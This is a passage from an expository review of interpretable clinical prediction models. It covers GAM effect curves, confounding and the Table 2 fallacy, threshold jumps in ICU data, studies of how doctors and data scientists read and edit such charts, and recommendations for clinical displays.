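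The fault is also hard to repair once someone has noticed it. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. With the term at zero, a patient with asthma in the first example would have a predicted risk of 9.3%, still less than half of the 20%. Redrawing the term requires a number that these data can't provide. If the researchers instead removed asthma and retrained the model, part of the pattern might reappear in the term for wheezing, another of the 46 attributes.

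### Why adjustment doesn't give the effect of a change

Each curve in the pneumonia model shows how predicted risk varies with one attribute while the other 45 are held fixed. It may not show the effect of changing that attribute alone, because that effect depends on what causes what.

A curve can mislead through confounding, when something missing from the model, such as frailty, affects both the attribute and the outcome. The asthma problem is slightly different because asthma itself leads to the extra care. Asthma may even lower the risk in a hospital that treats it this aggressively. But a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know the risk without that care.

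Adjusting for more attributes can also make a curve a worse estimate of the effect a reader has in mind. Medical papers often describe the patients in Table 1 and list all the coefficients from one regression in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn against reading all these coefficients as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke. Age and smoking may affect both HIV infection and stroke, so the model adjusts for them.

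If nothing else confounds the comparison, the HIV coefficient is the total effect of HIV. The smoking coefficient is only part of the effect of smoking, because the model holds HIV status fixed and so leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. The age coefficient leaves out any effect that age has through smoking or HIV.

Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured cause of both smoking and stroke, such as stress. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because stress affects HIV infection only through smoking. The smoking coefficient now includes some of the harm done by stress. The age coefficient is also wrong. If older people are more likely to smoke, a young smoker is more likely than an old one to be smoking because of stress, so comparing smokers of different ages also compares people with different amounts of stress.

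One model can thus give the right effect for one attribute and the wrong effect for the others. *Reflection on modern methods* concludes that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* even considers the coefficients of the adjustment variables not worth reporting. That would be too strict for a prediction model, because readers need to see every term to check it. But a page of 46 effect curves has the same problem as a Table 2 that lists every coefficient, because no single set of adjustments is right for all of them.

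In the pneumonia model, asthma may raise the risk partly by lowering blood oxygen, which has its own curve. If asthma added 0.8 to the log-odds in total and 0.6 of this came through low oxygen, the asthma term would be only 0.2, even if every patient received the same care.

The asthma term is even harder to interpret because another of the 46 attributes counts how many of ten diseases a patient has. Each of the ten, including asthma, also has its own term. With the count held fixed, the asthma term compares a patient who has asthma with one who has a different disease instead. The terms also aren't identifiable, because raising all ten disease terms by 0.3 and lowering the count's curve by 0.3 per disease leaves every prediction unchanged. This would change an asthma term of −0.22, which corresponds to 20% lower odds, to +0.08. As with the coma score and its parts, a reader has to add the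 asthma and count terms to find out what the model predicts for asthma as an additional disease.

### Jumps at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues try to learn from treatment effects hidden in the outcomes. A drop in recorded risk at a round number may show where doctors begin a treatment, as earlier studies suggested for the blood pressure dips in MIMIC-II. If so, patients on the other side of the threshold might benefit from the treatment too.

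They used the pneumonia records and three versions of the MIMIC database, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays that included intensive care. They fitted an explainable boosting machine to each dataset, using 100 bootstrap samples to calculate the uncertainty bands, and searched the curves for jumps and reversals. To test for a jump, they replaced the step with a straight line between the neighbouring points and measured how much worse the model fitted. To find reversals, they looked for peaks, where a curve stops rising and begins to fall. They ignored valleys because a healthy range in the middle normally produces one.

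Simulations showed how treatment could create both patterns. If doctors strictly follow a treatment threshold that is too high, the recorded risk rises until the threshold and then drops suddenly. If they follow it loosely, the sudden drop becomes a hump.

These were some of the patterns in real patients:

| Attribute | Recorded risk | Change in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen, pneumonia | Rises quickly from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then flat up to 80 | None reported |
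| Systolic pressure, pneumonia | Jumps up below 80 mmHg | None reported |
| Sodium, all MIMIC versions | Falls above 150 mEq/L | More water and electrolytes |
| Creatinine, MIMIC-IV | Highest from 3 to 5 mg/dL, then falls sharply | Continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and at 6 |

Urea nitrogen and creatinine are waste products that build up when the kidneys fail. Some patterns faded in the newer data. For example, the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, while the jump at 80 remained. Lengerich and colleagues attribute such changes to better care.

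For sodium and creatinine, they also looked at which treatments the patients received. The results only partly fit their explanation for creatinine. Dialysis first becomes much more common at 3 mg/dL, where the range of highest risk begins. They also conclude that treatment has lowered the risk of patients with very high creatinine below that of patients with healthy levels. But dialysis replaces some kidney function, so one would expect it to lower the risk to the healthy level at best.

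A risk below that level suggests that the patients differ in other ways. People with long-standing kidney failure can have very high creatinine for years while on regular dialysis. A creatinine level between 3 and 5 may more often mean that a severe illness has suddenly damaged the kidneys.

The jump in risk at a systolic pressure of 80 is even harder to explain by helpful treatment. In the simulations, a treatment that works lowers the recorded risk on the side of the threshold where doctors give it. Here the risk rises below 80, where patients are sicker and more likely to be treated, so either the treatment does harm at that point or the jump has another cause.

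Any bump will also be near a round number. If multiples of 5 count as round, every urea nitrogen value is within 2.5 of one. Trees place their steps where the outcomes in the training data change most, so a test on the same patients favours a step over a straight line. Chang and colleagues had already shown in simulations that tree models can produce jumps when the true curve is smooth. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data may cause some of the jumps and rely on the bootstrap bands to reveal them.

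### What it would take to move a threshold

The best threshold for treatment depends on the risk curves with and without treatment. In Lengerich and colleagues' model, treatment should start where the two curves cross. The records mostly show untreated patients on one side of the current threshold and treated patients on the other, so a single curve of recorded risk can't show where they cross.

A real jump can still provide useful evidence. Patients just below and just above a threshold are nearly alike apart from their treatment, so researchers can compare them using a method called regression discontinuity design. Suppose mortality is 12% just below the threshold and 9% just above it, while the share of patients treated rises from 20% to 80%. Treating an additional 60% of patients lowered mortality by three percentage points, so the benefit for patients whose treatment depended on the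 threshold is 3/0.6, or five percentage points.

This calculation is valid only if nothing else changes at the same value. If hospitals also move patients to another ward there, the drop may be due to the ward. The calculation is also invalid if doctors repeat or round measurements to get particular patients past the threshold. It can't be done for a gradual hump, because treatment doesn't change abruptly at any one value.

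Even a convincing result applies only near the threshold. It supports starting treatment slightly earlier but doesn't show how far to lower the threshold, because healthier patients have less to gain and the treatment's risks may stay the same. To choose between the current threshold and a much lower one, researchers would need to randomly assign patients or hospitals to each. Lengerich and colleagues agree that prospective studies are needed to establish cause, but they also describe the creatinine curve as an opportunity to help more patients through wider use of dialysis.

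Published cut-offs for predicting outcomes aren't a safe substitute. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* argues that these cut-offs often mark little more than the middle of the patient group studied.

Effect curves are more useful for checking a model and for suggesting what to study. Seeing the asthma plot could stop a hospital from using a model to decide whom to send home. In the pneumonia data, the age curve has a small jump at 67, which Caruana and colleagues tentatively link to retirement and changes in health insurance. Researchers could test this idea by comparing how long people wait before seeking care just before and just after retirement. The curves can also help predict deaths in a hospital that doesn't change how it cares for patients.

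Choosing a target for treatment requires causal evidence, and so does the depression study's advice to prioritise body weight and finances. Using a model to decide who goes home also changes patients' care, so hospitals have to test how those decisions affect patients. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed giving the predictions to randomly selected clinicians and comparing their patients' deaths, complications and admissions with those of other clinicians' patients.

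The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which clinicians could see a mortality model's predictions. The clinicians used fewer hospital resources, and their patients' well-being didn't suffer. A trial like this can show that a model is safe to use overall even if some of its curves are wrong about causes. But 1,743 patients may be too few to reveal harm to a small group, such as patients with asthma.

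## What doctors understand when they read effect curves

A doctor can catch a pattern like the one for asthma only by reading the chart correctly. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested this skill in twelve doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive care department of Münster University Hospital. Four had a scientific background, four were specialists, and four were residents, who are still training in a specialty.

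### A model small enough to review

Hegselmann and colleagues trained the model on 14,681 stays in MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. It is a GAM with stepped curves, plus surfaces for pairs of attributes. They drew the surfaces as heat maps, with colour showing the size of the contribution.

An existing benchmark for the same task turns 17 measurements into 714 attributes, too many for anyone to review. Hegselmann and colleagues kept only the mean and standard deviation of each measurement, which left 34 attributes and 561 possible pairs.

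| Model | AUC with 714 attributes | AUC with 34 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.848 | 0.794 |
| GAM with surfaces | 0.872 | 0.851 |

With 714 attributes, the GAM matched the AUC of the benchmark's best neural network (0.870). With fewer attributes, the GAM's AUC fell by 0.021 and logistic regression's fell by more than twice as much, probably because the longer list includes minimums and maximums that let a weighted sum imitate a curve. For the final model, the researchers kept 34 of the 561 heat maps, and the AUC was still 0.850. They didn't report results for a GAM without heat maps, so we don't know how much the heat maps improve accuracy, but most of them were clearly unnecessary.

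### Thirty statements about eight charts

Even the reduced model had 68 charts, so the doctors reviewed only four curves and four heat maps. The researchers chose half of these eight because they fitted medical knowledge and half because they contradicted it.

After watching a ten-minute training video, each doctor read contributions off the charts and found which values gave a certain contribution. They also judged three to five statements per chart, for example whether risk is lower at 35 breaths per minute than at 30. Finally, they decided whether to keep the chart in the model and rated how certain they were that they understood it.

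The doctors got 91% of the readings and 83% of the statements right. Guessing would give 50% on the statements, so someone who knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would score 83%. Specialists did best (89%) and residents worst (78%). The published margin of two percentage points was calculated as if all 360 answers were independent, but each doctor gave 30 of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The median certainty rating was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels, although about one answer in six was wrong.

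Curves for standard deviations caused the most reading errors. One showed how much a patient's oxygen saturation had varied over two days, which doctors rarely see as a number. Many patients had values near zero, where the software had created steps too narrow to see. Doctors also commented on risks that fluctuated with small changes in a value (seven times) and on strange behaviour at very high or low values (five times). Hegselmann and colleagues suggest using fewer steps than the default 256.

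The doctors' agreement about which charts to keep was close to what chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.01 (interval −0.07 to 0.10). Hegselmann and colleagues explain that some doctors kept most charts and would treat the predictions with caution, while others accepted only charts that matched their knowledge.

Different standards can't fully explain the disagreement, because doctors with different standards could still reject the same charts most often. If ten of the twelve doctors had kept each chart that fitted medical knowledge and four had kept each of the others, alpha would have been about 0.20. The doctors evidently distinguished the questionable charts less clearly than that. The researchers had also found it hard to decide which heat maps contradicted medical knowledge, so the doctors may have had good reasons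 to disagree.

The study also doesn't show whether doctors mistake a curve for the effect of treatment. Some statements use "is associated with" to link a value to a risk and others use "leads to", and doctors were not asked what would happen if someone changed the value.

### Curves and heat maps

The doctors judged statements about heat maps roughly as well as those about curves, but they liked the heat maps less. In seven comments, they complained of weak signals without sharp borders. The signals looked weak partly because the heat maps used the same risk scale as the curves, which made small contributions pale. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest giving heat maps their own scale, but then a trivial interaction could look as important as the effect of age.

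Each of these questions covered only one chart, which is easier than finding an attribute's full effect. In the final model, the mean of a measurement appears in one curve and, on average, three heat maps. To see what a higher heart rate does to a patient's predicted risk, a doctor would have to look up the change in each chart and add the changes together.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) includes a test closer to that task. Its model replaces heat maps with several curves per attribute, each for a stated group. A clinical version might have one albumin curve for patients over 70 and another for younger patients. The test used bike rentals, with one curve for the hour of the day on working days and another for days off. A reader can see from the working-day curve that moving from 8 to 10 am lowers the prediction by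 353 rentals. In the model with heat maps, the reader needs a curve and seven heat maps to work out the change, which also depends on the other attributes.

Twenty-five people, about half of them advanced or expert in machine learning, answered 54% of the questions correctly with the separate curves and 34% with the heat maps. The researchers didn't vary the order of the two displays or swap the datasets between them, so practice or easier data may explain part of the gap. None of the questions was clinical. The model with separate curves can also be less accurate. On ten classification datasets, it did worse than a GAM with surfaces on three and about equally well on seven.

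### From reading a chart to noticing a fault

Someone can describe every bump in a curve correctly without suspecting that one comes from bad data. To test whether people notice such faults, researchers have to plant some. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) did this in *Interpreting Interpretability*, with eleven data scientists at a large technology company.

The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For 10% of the high earners, the researchers replaced the recorded age with the average, 38, which created a spike in predicted income at that age. This is the same kind of fault as the dip at an oxygen ratio of 332 in the intensive care data. Six participants saw the curves of a GAM, and the other five saw plots from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction of an existing model among the attributes.

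Only four of the eleven participants noticed anything odd about age 38, although any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. One GAM user remarked on the spike but decided it "makes sense". Three participants noticed that education was in the model twice. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six planted problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

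Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those with GAM charts read them more accurately than those with SHAP charts and reported less mental effort, which favours effect curves. But when asked what the plots' vertical axis meant, only 1.9% of participants across both tools explained it accurately, and another 7.5% gave a partly accurate explanation.

Some participants saw summary charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important attributes appeared to matter most. They had less confidence in the model than the other participants did, but rated it about as ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness above neutral. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies that found similar over-trust among practitioners and lay users.

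Doctors might do better with clinical data, because they would know which jumps make no medical sense. But they may know less about how software fills in missing values. A fair test would be to plant such faults in a clinical model and show its curves to doctors.

### Trust and decisions

Recent studies with clinicians measure trust and decisions, but mostly with explanations other than effect curves. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten clinicians predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. They explained the predictions with SHAP charts, decision trees and diagrams of a Bayesian network, a model that links attributes by probabilities.

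Half of the predictions each clinician saw were wrong, but on average the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they accepted 72% of the wrong ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable. The clinicians also saw the correct predictions first, which may have made them more trusting. The study had no comparison group that saw predictions without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations raised agreement.

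In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians about three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate. Lists of each attribute's contribution to the prediction increased self-rated trust and understanding most. But all five cases involved patients whom both the model and an expert considered high-risk, so the study couldn't show whether clinicians would also trust a wrong prediction.

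In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), sixteen clinicians, including nurses and students, assessed the risk of death in kidney patients or of preterm birth. Each assessed five patients with the AI system and five without it. With the system, they felt more confident and reported less mental effort, but their accuracy was about the same. Each condition had only 80 assessments, so if about 75% were correct, a change in accuracy of less than roughly 14 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

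The system had four parts: a plot of an attribute's values against predicted risk in a sample of patients, a graph of the patient's risk over time, a ranked list of attributes, and a summary written by a language model. The study can't isolate the effect of the first from that of the other three. More confidence without better accuracy also isn't clearly an improvement, particularly since the researchers deliberately included some wrong predictions.

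### Redrawing a curve by hand

If doctors find a fault in one curve, they can change it without changing the others, because the model is additive. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program for making these changes. The user selects part of a stepped curve and chooses an edit. The program can draw a straight line across the selection, flatten it to the height at either end, set it to zero, or make the smallest change that leaves it only rising or only falling.

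A physician on the team edited a model that predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The dataset covered 26,564 children, and the team kept a fifth of them for testing. The temperature curve had a peak around 35.6 °C with no physiological explanation, so the physician replaced it with a straight line. The curve for fast breathing fluctuated but was roughly level over a range typical of asthma and other lung conditions that rarely require treatment for sepsis. A straight line would have removed the level stretch, so the physician used the smallest rising curve instead.

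The risk curve for blood pressure fell at very low pressures, where there were few patients and some of the readings were probably errors. Only 19 of the 5,000 patients in the program had a pressure more than 20 mmHg below normal for their age. The physician raised the risk for the lowest readings. This edit corrected the curve, but it also reflected the physician's preference for a false alarm over a missed case. A hospital could also get more alarms by lowering its alarm threshold, which would leave the estimated risks unchanged but affect all patients.

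After each edit, GAM Changer recalculates accuracy and AUC for all the loaded patients, for those in the selected range, or for a subgroup such as women. The narrower figures matter because overall accuracy barely changes after a small edit. When the team removed a drop in risk after age 100 from the pneumonia model, overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but the edit added two false alarms among the 28 patients affected. The program also showed that these patients were disproportionately women.

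For this check, the team loaded patients from the training data for both medical models, so the scores don't show how the edited models would perform on new patients. The scores also don't include calibration, which can get worse when someone deliberately raises a curve. Accuracy scores can't show whether a safety edit is right, because removing a harmful pattern that is really in the data may lower them. Wang and colleagues call accuracy a secondary measure and planned to follow the sepsis model in a hospital.

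Correlated attributes make editing riskier. In the earlier kidney example, Model B adds 1.5 × test 1 − 0.5 × test 2 to a constant of −2.2. A doctor sees the risk fall as test 2 rises, considers this absurd and sets that curve to zero. For a patient with a value of 1 on both tests, the predicted risk then rises from 23% to 33%, because the deleted curve had been offsetting an overly steep curve for test 1.

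If the analyst then refits the model without test 2, the slope for test 1 drops from 1.5 to about 1, and the prediction returns to about 23% because the curve for test 1 now includes the deleted effect. That is harmless here, but if the doctor had deleted a dangerous pattern, refitting could bring part of it back through another attribute's curve. GAM Changer lists attributes whose values are unusual among the selected patients, which can warn the user about links between attributes.

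Seven data scientists who tried the program on a loan model disagreed about what to edit, much as the doctors disagreed about which charts to keep. Five thought it plausible that people with very little debt were riskier borrowers, since they might have little experience with loans. Two of these five removed the pattern anyway. One argued that other attributes, such as the number of open accounts, would account for inexperience. But editing this curve doesn't change the others, so they would capture the removed effect only if the analyst refitted the model.

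### What a clinical display should include

A chart for doctors should show how many patients each part of the curve is based on. Hegselmann and colleagues had built histograms but left them out to keep the questionnaire simple, and one doctor complained about not knowing the patient counts. In the sepsis model, these counts helped the physician decide how to handle the lowest blood pressures. A histogram can also reveal filled-in values, like those at the oxygen ratio of 332.

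Hegselmann and colleagues left out confidence intervals too. A band around the curve would help doctors judge whether the fluctuations they complained about could be due to chance. None of these reader studies compared the same curves with and without a band, so it is unclear how well doctors would use one. The band should be labeled to show whether it covers variation across different samples of patients or only across repeated training on the same patients.

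The vertical axis needs to be translated into absolute risk. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* reports a user study in which additive models on the log-odds scale gave limited and misleading explanations. The Münster questionnaire used base-10 logarithms, but the model's constant of −2.48 corresponds to the published risk of 7.7% only with natural logarithms. A contribution of +0.15 raises that risk to 10.6% in base 10 but to 8.8% with natural logarithms. Few doctors would notice the difference, and they shouldn't have to check which base was used. The display could show the assessed patient's risk before and after the contribution.

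An effect curve should also have a label that explains what zero means. For a centred curve, the label could be "0 = average for intensive care patients in Boston, 2001–2012". Without it, readers may think zero means no risk, as Olier and colleagues did with their curves, or the point where risk starts to rise, as in the depression study.

Missing values should have their own mark beside the curve, with the number of patients and, if known, why nobody took the measurement. Hegselmann and colleagues plotted them this way, so the doctors could see how the model treats a patient without a measurement. The AUC was practically the same as when they filled the gaps with averages.
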